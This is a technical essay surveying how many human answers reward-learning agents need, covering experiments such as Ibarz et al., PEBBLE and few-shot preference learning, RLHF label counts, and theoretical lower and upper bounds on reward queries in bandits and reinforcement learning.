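
Ibarz and colleagues expect about 750 comparisons an hour, each providing at most one bit of information, and call this an inefficient way to learn from people. An agent that starts out acting at random also produces clips that contain little to judge. Their 2018 method deals with both problems by adding recordings of an expert playing the game.

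The agent first learns to imitate the recordings, so even its earliest clips resemble real play. People or a scripted teacher then compare its clips, as in the 2017 method, and the agent trains on the resulting r-hat. The recordings stay in its memory throughout. In some runs, the program also pairs each early clip with one from the expert and labels the expert's as better. This adds 1,000 labels to the first 500 comparisons without further queries.

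The full schedule uses 6,800 comparisons in 50 million steps. With 25-step clips, the teacher sees at most 340,000 steps, or 0.68%, and gives one answer for about every 7,400 steps. The smallest schedule has 1,133 comparisons and covers 0.11%. Recording human play also took time, from about 12 minutes for Breakout to 84 minutes for Qbert, compared with nine hours for the full set of labels. Counting the Qbert recordings as steps judged by a person would raise the full schedule's share from 0.68% to 0.83%.

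With about 1,000 comparisons, the agents already beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where rewards are rare, comparisons alone produced no progress. In Enduro, the demonstrations hurt performance because the expert played rather badly.

A scripted teacher supplied the labels in most of these experiments. Contractors supplied them in one version of the method, with 6,800 and 3,400 labels. Agents trained on the contractors' labels did about as well as those trained on the scripted teacher's in most games and better in BeamRider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors made mistakes at a rate of 5% to 10%, which explains part of the gap in Montezuma's Revenge.

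The score depends on more than the number of labels. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the 2017 method without demonstrations, using a different reinforcement learning algorithm and 6,800 labels. Their agent scored 5,800 on Qbert, while they list 13,000 for the original agent, which used 5,500 labels. On Breakout, their agent scored 100 and the original scored 20. Fewer labels sometimes gave a higher score, and with half as many, their agent reached 7,800 on Qbert.

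Ibarz and colleagues also say that a fair comparison would be with an agent that sees the true reward on only 1% of its steps. They expect that agent to perform very poorly, but they report no results for it. If they are right, their own agent's performance comes from the rewards that r-hat predicts for the other 99%.

### PEBBLE

The 2017 method needs so many steps partly because its learning algorithms use recent experience and then discard it. Other algorithms store old steps and learn from them repeatedly, so they need far fewer. But with a learned reward, the stored steps carry scores from earlier and worse versions of r-hat, and those outdated scores can make training unstable.

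*PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) solves this by recomputing the score of every stored step each time r-hat changes. Suppose an early r-hat gives the corridor robot +2 for bumping into the wall, and later answers correct the mistake. The robot would keep learning from the old +2 if its recorded bumps were not relabelled with the corrected score. Relabelling therefore lets a new answer also improve what the agent learns from its past steps.

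PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone answers a question. For the first 10,000 steps, the agent gets a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

exploration reward = log(distance from the state to its k-th nearest neighbour)

The neighbours are states that the agent has already stored. A state far from all of them earns a high reward, so the agent visits a wider range of states and has more varied behaviour for a person to judge when the queries begin. On a task with a four-legged robot, relabelling improved performance significantly, and exploration improved it further.

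On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward after 1,400 scripted answers. An updated version of the 2017 method received up to 2,100 answers and still performed worse than its own counterpart trained on the true reward.

PEBBLE makes better use of each answer, yet the teacher sees a larger share of the steps. In two of the walking and running tasks, the program sent the teacher 140 pairs of 50-step clips every 20,000 steps. This used up the 1,400 comparisons after about 200,000 steps. The clips contained 140,000 steps, or 70% of the agent's experience to that point. If the agent then trained without further comparisons up to a million steps, the share would still be 14%.

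The figures for robotic manipulation are similar. On Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, PEBBLE used between 2,500 and 50,000 scripted answers to questions about clips of 10 steps each. During the part of training that included questions, there was one question for every 38 steps the agent took, and the clips contained about 53% of those steps.

So a low percentage does not by itself show that a method is efficient. An agent that wastes experience takes more steps for the same number of questions, which lowers its percentage. The person's workload depends on the number of answers and the time each one takes.

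By that measure, PEBBLE's results with real people are promising. Lee and colleagues, acting as the trainers, taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. Each comparison showed two one-second clips, so 50 comparisons contain only 100 seconds of footage. Other behaviours, such as a four-legged robot waving one leg, took 200 comparisons. No session needed more than an hour of human time. But the trainers were experts on the method, and neither backflip had a score, so we can't tell whether the two robots learned it equally well.

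### Reusing judgments across tasks

PEBBLE starts each new task with an untrained reward model, whereas *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2022) starts with one already trained on related tasks. A model trained on opening windows and drawers should need fewer human answers to learn what opening a door looks like.

The method uses meta-learning, which looks for starting parameters that adapt quickly. For each earlier task, the program makes a trial update to the reward model using that task's comparisons. It then measures the loss after the update and adjusts the starting parameters to reduce it. On a new task, the model returns to these starting parameters after every round of questions and adapts to all the answers collected so far.

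After training on ten Meta-World tasks, the method learned six new ones from 200 to 2,500 scripted answers each, a twentieth of the number PEBBLE had used. Its success rate was near 100% on almost all of them, while PEBBLE learned nothing useful from the same number of answers.

A simulated cheetah trained for 500,000 steps to run at a speed that had not appeared in earlier tasks. Its performance levelled off after about 100 scripted answers, each on a pair of 25-step clips. Those answers covered 5,000 steps, or 1% of the training. PEBBLE did not come close to that performance with 1,000 answers.

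The questions were few enough for a person to answer. One expert user gave between 36 and 100 answers per task on four tasks. This took from about 22 minutes to an hour, while the user trained four agents side by side. In the door-closing task, the 100 comparisons contained 5% of the steps the agent took during the period of questioning.

These counts leave out the earlier tasks. Hejna and Sadigh trained the Meta-World model on ten tasks with 25 variations each and 6,000 comparisons per variation, a total of 1.5 million. The true rewards were known, so no person had to label the comparisons. At 4 seconds each, a person would have needed about 1,700 hours. On the hardest new task, the method saved 47,500 answers compared with PEBBLE. If people had supplied all the labels, the method would have needed roughly 32 such tasks to save as many answers as the earlier tasks required. It reduces total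 human labeling when the earlier tasks already have reward functions, or when there are many new tasks to learn.

### The counts side by side

In the table, the steps shown to the teacher include both clips in each comparison. For rows marked "while asking", the steps taken cover only the period when the agent was still sending questions, so the share over the whole run would be lower.

| Experiment | Who answered | Comparisons | Steps taken | Share of steps shown | Steps per answer |
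|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, Atari | Contractors; scripted teacher in other runs | 5,500 | 50 million | 0.55% | 9,100 |
| Christiano and colleagues, MuJoCo | Mostly contractors; scripted teacher in other runs | 700 | About 10 million (estimate) | 0.2–0.8% | 14,000 |
| Christiano and colleagues, staying level in Enduro | The researchers | 1,300 | 4 million or 1 million | 1.6% or 6.5% | 3,100 or 770 |
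| Ibarz and colleagues, Atari | Mostly a scripted teacher; contractors in some runs | 6,800 | 50 million | 0.68% | 7,400 |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, walking and running | Scripted teacher | 1,400 | 200,000 while asking | 70% | 140 |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, hardest arm tasks | Scripted teacher | 50,000 | 1.9 million while asking | 53% | 38 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, hardest arm task | Scripted teacher | 2,500 | 625,000 while asking | 20% | 250 |
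| Hejna and Sadigh, running at a set speed | Scripted teacher | 100 | 500,000 | 1% | 5,000 |
| Hejna and Sadigh, closing a door | One expert user | 100 | 100,000 while asking | 5% | 1,000 |

### Work from 2026

Recent methods need still fewer answers, but they differ in what the agent has before the first question. *OPRIDE* (2026) reports good results on Meta-World with as few as ten queries. Its agent learns offline, from a fixed set of recordings. The program picks the pairs of recordings that should reveal most about the best policy, fits r-hat to the answers, and uses r-hat to score all the recordings. Ten answers are enough only because someone has already collected the recordings. The agent takes no new steps during training, so the share of its steps that a person judges has no clear meaning.

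*UBP2* (2026) lists the extra resources that earlier methods relied on, such as recorded experience, human demonstrations, and reward models trained on similar tasks. Its own agent uses none of them. It learns a model of its environment and the reward together, from only its own steps and the answers to its queries. Its label count is therefore a stricter test than one from a method that starts with a large dataset.

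*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) measures feedback in minutes instead of queries, because preferences take longer to give than sparse labels. It calculates the time by multiplying the number of queries by the average time for each type. After 20 minutes of feedback, every method that used preferences performed considerably better than the one that used sparse labels, but plain preferences had no obvious effect on safety.

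### Language models

Developers also use learned reward models to train language models, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but the share of steps judged means little there because it depends on what counts as a step. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token is a step, a rater who compares two answers judges hundreds of steps, but if each answer is a step, the rater judges two. The model also has no physics or game rules to discover, since each step just adds a token to the text. Researchers therefore compare the number of labels that different methods need. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 9 billion parameters and updated it continually as new labels arrived. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a model trained on 200,000 labels collected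 in advance. In one version of their method, the model writes 16 answers to each prompt and the rater compares two of them. The model then writes 16 answers to each of an equal number of new prompts, and r-hat alone scores those, so the rater sees two of every 32 answers, or about 6%. The rater in these experiments was a reward model, based on a larger language model and trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues also expect a million labels to be as effective as a billion, but this is an extrapolation they have not tested.

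## What do the lower bounds say must be paid for?

Experiments show how many answers particular agents needed. Theorists instead look for a lower bound, a number of steps or answers below which no algorithm can guarantee success.

A lower bound has to cover a whole class of problems, because a single problem can always be solved by luck. A program that outputs "always go right" solves the corridor without taking a single step, but it fails in a corridor with the dock on the left. A minimax lower bound means that for every algorithm, the class contains at least one problem on which it needs at least the stated amount of data, though other problems in the class may be far easier.

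### The bound on episodes

The standard result concerns problems with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, where each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. The agent has to find an ε-optimal policy, one whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that in the worst case this takes a number of episodes of order

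H³ · S · A / ε²

where "of order" means that constant factors are left out. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, 20 steps per episode and ε = 1, the formula gives 80 million episodes, or 1.6 billion steps. At 4 seconds per answer, a person would need more than 850 years of full-time work to score them all.

The complete theorem multiplies the formula by log(1/δ)/3,456, where δ is the algorithm's allowed probability of failure and is at most 1/16. It also assumes that an action's effects can change from step to step within an episode. If they are the same at every step, H² replaces H³, and the number of episodes in the example falls to 4 million.

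### A problem built to be hard

Darwiche Domingues and colleagues proved the bound using a family of problems in which the agent must find one slightly better action among many. A version with 1,114 states, 10 actions and 20 steps is close to the example above.

The agent starts in a waiting state, which it can leave at any of six moments. It then moves through a tree of states, choosing among ten branches three times, to reach one of 1,000 end points. There it picks one of ten actions, which takes it to either a good state or a bad one, where it stays until the episode ends. The good state gives 1 point on each of the last ten steps, and all other rewards are zero. The agent loses nothing by waiting because the rewards start only at step 11.

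Every choice but one leads to the good state with probability 0.5, for an expected total of 5. The exception is one action at one end point at one moment, which leads there with probability 0.7, for an expected total of 7. To come within 1 point of the best policy, the agent has to make this choice more than half the time.

There are 6 × 1,000 × 10 = 60,000 combinations of moment, end point and action. Each episode tests one of them and ends in either the good state or the bad one. Telling a probability of 0.7 from 0.5 takes on the order of 1/0.2² = 25 episodes, so testing every combination takes roughly 1.5 million episodes. The agent has to test the combinations separately because the result of one contains no information about the others.

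The proof makes this argument exact by comparing each problem with a reference problem that has no better action. If an algorithm tries some combination only a few times in the reference problem, it will usually behave the same way when that combination is the better one, and so fail to find it. The algorithm therefore has to try almost every combination enough times to detect whether it is better. For the version with 1,114 states and δ = 1/16, an inequality in the proof gives a minimum of about 520,000 episodes, or 10 million steps.

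That minimum is far below 1.6 billion steps because it includes the constants. The larger figure indicates scale and is not a proven minimum. But the formula does describe how the experience needed grows in the worst case. Doubling the number of states doubles it, and halving ε quadruples it. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues list existing algorithms that match the formula, up to constants and logarithmic factors, when ε is small enough.

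The construction also explains the factor H³. One factor of H comes from the number of moments at which the agent can leave the waiting state. The other two come from the accuracy required. In a longer episode the good state gives reward for more steps, so a smaller difference in probability changes the expected return by the same ε points. That difference is proportional to ε/H, and detecting it takes a number of tries proportional to H²/ε².

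Real tasks are rarely this hard to learn. Similar screens in an Atari game usually call for similar actions, and a neural network can use that similarity to learn from far fewer steps than the formula gives.

### The rewards can be known in advance

All 60,000 problems have the same reward function, which gives 1 point for each step in the good state during the last ten steps and 0 otherwise. They differ only in their transition probabilities. The lower bound would therefore not change if a researcher gave the agent the complete reward function before the first episode. The agent would need no reward queries, but it would still need at least 520,000 episodes to learn how to reach the good state.

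The bound therefore applies to experience. It also applies to reward queries only if the agent receives a reward at every step, as ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms do. An agent that did not know the reward function but had a teacher who gave exact scores could ask once about each combination of state, action and step in the episode. With 1,000 states, that is at most 200,000 questions, or at most one for every 8,000 of the 1.6 billion steps.

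A more recent theorem makes the separation explicit. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, studies a learner that receives the full table of rewards at the start and has a generative model, a simulator that returns a next state for any chosen state and action. Only these next states count as samples.

Wang's problems have no fixed end, so H stands for 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. It is 20 when γ = 0.95. Even with a single known reward function, any learner that succeeds at least three times in four needs at least

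(S − 2) · A · H³ / (12,288 · ε²)

draws from the simulator, provided that ε is no more than H/64. For 1,000 states, 10 actions, H = 20 and ε = 0.3, this comes to about 72,000 draws. The figure isn't directly comparable with the episodic one, because it is a number of single steps and H has a different meaning.

Wang obtains the factor H³ from rare exits. With H = 20, every action leaves the agent where it is 19 times out of 20. Otherwise it moves the agent to a state where it stays for good, and the actions differ only in which final state they tend to lead to. The learner needs 20 draws on average to see one exit, and only exits help it compare the actions. Knowing the exact value of each final state does not make exits more frequent.

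The same reasoning applies to the remark by Kong and Yang that standard algorithms need more reward queries in more complex environments. They put the minimum number of queries on the order of

max(dim_R, dim_P)² / ε²

where dim_R measures the complexity of the reward function and dim_P that of the transitions. The transitions enter the formula only because a standard algorithm asks at every step. If dim_R is 10, dim_P is 1,000 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 100 million queries. With dim_R alone it would give 10,000.

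### What it costs to leave the reward until later

An agent that explores before it queries any rewards, as Kong and Yang's does, avoids those extra queries but may need more experience. Wang cites a proof by Ridel and Cohen that an agent needs on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes if it must explore first and then handle any reward function. This is S times the bound for a known reward, so with 1,000 states, the 80 million episodes become 80 billion.

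With a known reward, the agent only has to estimate how good the next state will be on average. If the reward could be anything, it has to estimate how likely each of the 1,000 next states is, since the reward could depend on any of them.

An agent that can narrow down the possible rewards avoids most of these extra draws. Wang proves that if the learner knows m reward functions in advance and must be ready for any weighted mixture of them, the number of draws grows by a factor of about 1 + log(m), and by at most a factor of S, apart from logarithmic terms in the other quantities. For 1,000 known reward functions the factor is about 8, so one set of experience can serve many tasks.

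### Bandits, where fewer answers mean lower performance

In a bandit, the agent has no transitions to learn, so a limit on reward queries is a limit on everything it can learn.

Efroni, Merlis and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Budget Matching for Sequential Budgeted Learning*, give the agent A actions with rewards between 0 and 1, and T rounds but only B queries. Rewards that it does not see still count. They prove that for any algorithm there is a bandit problem with an expected regret of at least

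(1/140) · min( T · √(A/B), T )

Suppose the agent divides its B queries equally among A actions, so each gets B/A. Its estimate of each action's average reward is then accurate to about √(A/B). If two actions differ by less than that, the agent can't reliably tell which is better. A wrong choice loses up to √(A/B) per round, or T · √(A/B) over T rounds.

If an agent queries every round, B = T and the bound is √(AT)/140, which is the usual bandit result apart from the constant. If B is 1% of T, the bound is ten times as high. The table shows the effect for ten actions and a million rounds.

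| Queries | Share of rounds | T · √(A/B) | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 3,200 | 23 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 10,000 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 32,000 | 226 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 714 |

The factor 1/140 makes the proven losses small, but it does not change how fast they grow. Efroni and colleagues describe algorithms whose regret grows at the same rate, up to logarithmic factors. A better algorithm therefore cannot remove the tenfold increase in the worst case. The same holds if the agent may exceed its budget on some runs, as long as it averages no more than B queries.

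This result agrees with Tucker and colleagues' bound for queries that carry a fee. If we ignore the number of actions and choose B so that the total fees equal the regret of about T/√B, the sum of the two grows at the same rate as their bound. Efroni and colleagues prefer a budget because a fee must be in the same units as the reward. For example, a company that asks its users to rate recommendations knows that frequent requests annoy them, but it may have no way to express that annoyance in units of reward.

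A reward model can reduce the loss if it lets one answer inform the agent about many actions. Efroni and colleagues also study the linear bandit, where the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the action, much like TAMER's model for Tetris. Here the regret is at least

d · T / (80 · √B)

for some problem with d features. The number of actions no longer appears. The agent could have infinitely many to choose from, because it only has to learn d weights. But B enters the formula exactly as before, so querying 1% of the rounds still raises the bound tenfold. Even when the linear form is exactly right, the model lowers the number of unknowns but does not make up for the answers that the agent never received.

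### When to spend the budget

An agent with a limited query budget also has to decide when to ask. The simplest rule, a greedy one, is to ask whenever the budget allows and otherwise repeat a policy chosen at random from those used so far. Efroni and colleagues show that if the situations the agent meets are random and the budget does not depend on them, this rule's regret in basic and linear bandits grows at the lowest possible rate, up to logarithmic factors.

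The greedy rule can fail badly when the arrival of new queries depends on the type of case the agent meets. Suppose there are two types of case, and the agent receives one new query in about half of the rounds, but only when the case is of the first type. This could happen if a labeller works only during the day and the second type arrives only at night. The greedy agent uses each query at once, always on the first type, and learns nothing about the second. Efroni and colleagues prove that it can then lose at least a quarter of a point per round on average, however long it runs.

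Their alternative, confidence-budget matching, saves queries for actions about which the agent is still uncertain. For each action, the agent keeps a confidence interval, a range that very probably contains the action's true average reward. It asks for the reward only if

width of the interval ≥ α / √B(t)

where B(t) is the total budget released by round t, and α is set according to the type of problem. In a basic bandit, α is proportional to √A, apart from a logarithmic factor. The interval narrows in proportion to one over the square root of the number of answers, so the rule amounts to asking about an action until it has received about B(t)/A answers. With ten actions and a budget of 10,000, the agent stops asking about an action after roughly 1,000 answers and keeps the rest of the budget for the other nine.

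In the example with the labeller, the agent soon has enough answers about the first type of case and stops asking about it, which leaves queries for the night. With this rule, the regret grows at the lowest possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary chooses both the cases and the budget. The agent also doesn't need to know how many queries it will receive later. Efroni and colleagues found this surprising, since that knowledge should help an agent plan.

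### A limited budget in reinforcement learning

Efroni and colleagues apply the same rule to problems with transitions. The agent sees every state it passes through and can ask for the reward of any step in the episode. After T episodes, its regret is at most of order

√(S·A·H³·T) + sum over episodes t of √(L·H²/B(t))

plus smaller terms and logarithmic factors. L is the number of combinations of state, action and step in the episode that give a reward other than zero. It can be at most S · A · H.

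The first part of the formula does not depend on the budget, and no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case. Darwiche Domingues and colleagues prove that regret must grow at least as fast as √(H³SAT), using the same construction, in which all problems share one known reward. Even an agent with unlimited reward queries would incur this regret while learning the transitions.

The second part is the regret that comes from having few answers. Suppose every combination can give a reward (L = S · A · H) and the agent receives one query per episode (B(t) = t). The sum is then about 2 · √(S·A·H³·T), the same order as the regret from learning the transitions. An ordinary algorithm sees H rewards per episode, but the agent can see just one and its regret still grows at the same rate. With 20 steps per episode, it queries the reward on roughly 5% of its steps.

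The agent can save reward queries because mistakes about transitions do more harm than mistakes about rewards. A wrong estimate of one reward affects a single step, whose reward is at most 1, while a wrong estimate of where an action leads can affect every later reward in the episode. The agent therefore needs more data on transitions than on rewards. The saving disappears in a bandit, where each episode is one step long, because one query per episode is then one query per step.

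When rewards are rare, the agent can make even fewer queries, provided it knows L, the number of combinations of state, action and step that give reward, or an upper limit on L. It then needs only one query every S · A · H / L episodes. In the 1,114-state version of the hard problem, only the good state gives reward, and only on the last ten steps. With ten actions, L is 10 × 10 = 100 out of 222,800 combinations. One query every 2,228 episodes, or about every 45,000 steps, is enough to keep the regret at the same order.

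With fewer queries than that, the second part of the formula is the larger one, and it grows tenfold when the budget is cut to a hundredth, just as in a bandit. The formula is a guarantee for one algorithm, though, and Efroni and colleagues prove lower bounds only for bandits. Another algorithm might need fewer queries, especially if it can infer the reward in one state from the rewards in others. Theirs can't, because it treats each combination as a separate unknown.

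## How can the number of questions stay small while the environment grows?

An agent needs fewer answers if it can predict the reward of one step from the rewards of others. It can do this when the reward depends on only a few features of each step. Suppose a cleaning robot works in a house, and the person who judges it cares only about whether a step picks up dirt and whether it damages something. The chance that the person calls a step "good" might be:

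| What happens in the step | Chance of "good" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 |
| The robot picks up dirt | 0.8 |
| The robot damages something | 0.1 |
| The robot picks up dirt and damages something | 0.6 |

Picking up dirt raises the chance by 0.5, and damage lowers it by 0.2. Once the robot knows the chances for an uneventful step, a step with only dirt and a step with only damage, it can work out the chance for a step with both. These numbers are the same in a house with ten rooms as in one with a thousand, although the robot needs far longer to explore the larger house.

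Two theorems use this idea to give upper bounds on the number of reward queries needed. Kong and Yang prove one for good/bad labels, and Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) prove the other for comparisons in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* Both bounds depend on how complicated the reward is, and neither grows with the number of states.

### What the agent has to assume

In Kong and Yang's model, the person calls a step z "good" with probability f\*(z) and "bad" otherwise. The true reward is 1 if f\*(z) is above one half, meaning the person would call the step good more often than bad, and 0 otherwise. The agent does not know f\*, but it starts with a set of candidate functions called the reward class.

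The first assumption is realizability, which means that the reward class contains f\*. In the house, the class might consist of every function with a base chance, a fixed effect for dirt and a fixed effect for damage. If the person does not mind damage in the cellar, no function in this class fits them exactly, so realizability fails and the theorem no longer applies.

The size of the class also matters, and the reward-class dimension measures it. Kong and Yang take the larger of two quantities. One is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest list of steps on which each new step can still be a surprise. Formally, a step z is independent of the earlier steps z₁, …, zₙ, at a tolerance η, if the class contains two candidates f and f′ with

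√( sum over i of (f(zᵢ) − f′(zᵢ))² ) ≤ η  and  |f(z) − f′(z)| > η

These two candidates nearly agree on everything the person has judged so far but disagree on z. In the house, the same can happen at each entry in the list "nothing, dirt, damage": two candidates can nearly agree on the entries before it but disagree on that one. A step with both dirt and damage adds no new information if the chances for those three entries are known exactly.

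The other quantity, the Kolmogorov dimension, is based on the number of candidate functions needed to approximate every function in the class to within η. With d adjustable weights, this number is roughly (1/η)^d, and dividing its logarithm by log(1/η) gives d. For a weighted sum of d features, both quantities are of order d, regardless of the number of states.

The last assumption is a margin. There must be a number Δ above zero such that

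|f\*(z) − 1/2| > Δ for every step z

In the house, the person's answers are closest to random for a step with both dirt and damage, where the probability that they call the step good is 0.1 away from one half. Kong and Yang give the example of an expert who is right at least 80% of the time, which makes Δ 0.3. If the person answers almost at random about some type of step, Δ is close to zero and the agent needs a huge number of answers to tell whether that type is good.

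### Exploring first and asking afterwards

The algorithm has five stages:

1. **Explore.** The agent runs a fixed number of episodes with every reward set to zero. It adds a bonus for actions it has rarely tried in a given state, so it plans routes to the parts of the environment it knows least. It records every step.
2. **Choose the questions.** For each position in the episode (first step, second step and so on), the program has a pool of recorded steps. It picks the step on which the candidates disagree most, counting only pairs of candidates that nearly agree on the steps already picked. It repeats this N times.
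3. **Ask.** The person labels each chosen step good or bad.
4. **Fit.** The program finds the candidate with the smallest squared error on the labels. It sets r-hat to 1 wherever this candidate is above one half and to 0 elsewhere.
5. **Plan.** The program computes a policy from r-hat and the recorded transitions. The agent takes no more steps, and the person answers no more questions.

Stage 2 uses none of the person's answers, because whether two candidates agree on a step depends only on the candidates. The program can therefore write the whole list of questions in advance, and several people can answer the same list. In the house, once the list contains enough steps with dirt, the program moves on to damage, whatever the person later says about the dirt.

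Kong and Yang's agent explores the environment before the first question, whereas the agent in the 2017 method needed new labels as it reached new situations.

The program can also reuse the recordings for a new task in the same environment by repeating stages 2 to 5 with new labels. To prepare for many tasks at once, the agent has to explore only slightly more, by a factor that grows with a power of the logarithm of the number of tasks. If someone else has already recorded the transitions, the program can skip exploration and needs the same number of labels, but the policy may be poor in situations that the recordings rarely cover.

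### Why a limited number of labels is enough

Kong and Yang prove that, with high probability, r-hat is correct on every recorded step after a number of queries of order

H · dim² / Δ²

where dim is the reward-class dimension. The factor H appears because they let the reward function differ from one position in the episode to the next, and the program learns each one separately. For a single position, N = dim²/Δ² queries are enough. The proof goes as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

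The person's answers are noisy, so the fitted candidate will not match f\* exactly. The gap between them, defined as the square root of the squared differences summed over all the chosen steps, is at most about √dim. A larger class contains more candidates that could fit the noise by chance, and the Kolmogorov dimension limits how many there are.

Picking a step forces the remaining candidates closer together on that step and every similar one, and the eluder dimension limits how often a large disagreement can recur. The disagreements on the N picked steps, each measured when the program picks the step, add up to at most about dim · √N.

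The program always picks the largest disagreement in the pool, and the disagreement on a step never grows as the list gets longer. After N picks, the disagreement on every step in the pool is therefore no larger than the average so far, which is at most about

dim · √N / N = dim / √N

With N of order dim²/Δ², this falls below Δ/2. The fitted function and f\* are both candidates and nearly agree on the chosen steps, so they differ by at most Δ/2 on every step in the pool. Rounding in the algorithm can add another Δ/2. Since f\* is more than Δ away from one half, the fitted function is on the same side of one half as f\*, and the label is correct. In the house, the program might estimate 0.55 for a step with both dirt and damage when the true chance is 0.6, but the step is labeled good either way because both numbers are above one half.

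This last part of the proof is also why ε does not appear in the bound. The labels in the pool are exactly right, so the agent needs more experience to come closer to the best possible total, but no more answers.

A policy may also reach steps that are missing from the pool. If the agent treats every state separately, a step still unrecorded after thorough exploration must be hard to reach, so it adds little to any policy's total reward. For environments that the agent describes by features, Kong and Yang also assume that states fall into a limited number of hidden groups. The recorded steps are then a fair sample of what any policy will meet.

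The algorithm needs Δ as an input, but Δ is rarely known in advance. Kong and Yang therefore also give a version that tries Δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and checks after each round whether the fitted probabilities stay far enough from one half. This adds only a logarithmic factor to the number of queries.

The margin condition is harder to drop. Kong and Yang also study a weaker condition, which allows some steps to be arbitrarily close calls as long as every policy rarely reaches them. Their bound on queries then grows at least as fast as the square of the number of episodes. That is more than the number of steps the agent takes, so the bound no longer guarantees any saving.

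### A small simulation

Kong and Yang tested the algorithm on a randomly generated problem with 20 states and two steps per episode. The agent had ten actions at the first step and three at the second, and the reward class consisted of weighted sums of five features. A program supplied the labels. The margin was 0.05, so on the hardest steps an answer could be right only about 55% of the time.

The agent explored for 2,000 steps and then needed about 150 queries to find a policy within 0.01 of the best possible total, or one query for every 13 steps. The results are averages over 100 trials. In a separate test with the number of queries fixed at 100, the reliability of the teacher made a large difference:

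| Margin | Average shortfall from the best total |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 |

For this problem, the formula H · dim²/Δ² gives a bound of 20,000 queries, ten times the number of steps the agent took. The algorithm used fewer than 200 queries, so the bound can be far higher than the number needed.

The simulation provides little evidence about larger environments, though. Every episode begins in the same state, so there are at most about 70 state-action pairs to judge, and 150 queries is roughly two per pair. Kong and Yang also fixed the 2,000 steps beforehand and report no results for other numbers of states. The claim that the number of queries stays the same as the environment grows therefore depends on the proof.

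### Asking only when the candidates disagree

Wang and colleagues use an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, without making the agent explore first. The algorithm needs a reward for every step, so they put a program called a preference-to-reward interface between it and the person. The interface supplies each reward but rarely has to ask the person a question.

The person's answers are comparisons. The probability that the person prefers step z₁ to step z₂ is

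σ( r(z₁) − r(z₂) )

where σ is a known function that rises from near 0 to near 1. With σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), this is the Bradley-Terry formula that Christiano and colleagues used for clips. The interface records one reference step, z₀, and asks the person to compare other steps with it. It also keeps a set of plausible reward functions, which at the start is the whole reward class. When the algorithm requests the reward for a step z, the interface does the following:

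1. If it has supplied a reward for z before, it returns the same value.
2. Otherwise it computes r(z) − r(z₀) for every plausible reward function. If all the results lie within a small tolerance of each other, it returns one of them.
3. If they do not, it asks the person to compare z with z₀ m times. It converts the share of answers in favour of z into a reward difference and returns that. It then drops every reward function that does not fit the stored differences.

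For example, the reward difference is about 0.5 if 62% of the answers favour z, because σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62, and about 1 if 73% do. The algorithm's rewards are all relative to z₀, which does no harm in episodes of fixed length.

In the house, the interface would ask the person about dirt, damage and perhaps an uneventful step. After that, the plausible reward functions all give the same reward for each kind of step, so the algorithm can train for billions of steps without another question.

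The number of comparisons this takes is of order

d² / (α² · g(ε)²)

where d is the eluder dimension of the reward class, with a constant added to each function because comparisons cannot reveal the zero point. The formula comes from multiplying two numbers. The interface consults the person about at most d different steps, because the plausible reward functions still disagreed about each of them, and the eluder dimension is the longest possible list of such steps. For each one it needs m comparisons, where m is of order d/(α² · g(ε)²). The d in m is there because small errors in up to d stored differences add up, so each difference has to be more accurate.

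The algorithm needs the same number of steps as it would with the true rewards, whereas exploring first can take far more experience. Training also pauses for the person at most d times, once for each batch of comparisons, rather than at every step.

### What α and g measure

α is the smallest slope of σ over the range of possible reward differences. It measures how precisely a share of answers determines a reward. If each step's reward is between 0 and 1, differences run from −1 to 1, and the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is smallest at the two ends, at about 0.2. An error of one percentage point in the share of answers then causes an error of up to 0.05 in the reward.

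Comparing whole episodes makes α much smaller, because the total rewards of two 20-step episodes can differ by 20, where the curve's slope is about two billionths. Wang and colleagues warn that α can shrink exponentially with episode length, but they conjecture that a finer analysis could avoid this.

An α of zero can describe a person who never makes a mistake, but it would make learning impossible. Suppose a robot can either leave a room half clean for certain or use a risky method that leaves it spotless half the time and dirty half the time. The person always prefers spotless to half clean and half clean to dirty. If half clean is worth 0, spotless 1 and dirty −0.5, the risky method averages 0.25 and is better. If spotless is instead worth 0.5 and dirty −1, it averages −0.25 and is worse. The person gives the same answers in both cases, so no number of comparisons between these outcomes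 can show which method to use.

A person who sometimes makes mistakes provides the missing information. Mistakes are more common when two outcomes are close in value, so the agent can estimate the size of the difference from how often the person's answers conflict. This works only if the agent knows σ. Wang and colleagues prove that otherwise the best policy can again be impossible to identify. In Kong and Yang's setting, however, a perfect teacher is ideal because each step is worth either 0 or 1, so the agent has no sizes to learn.

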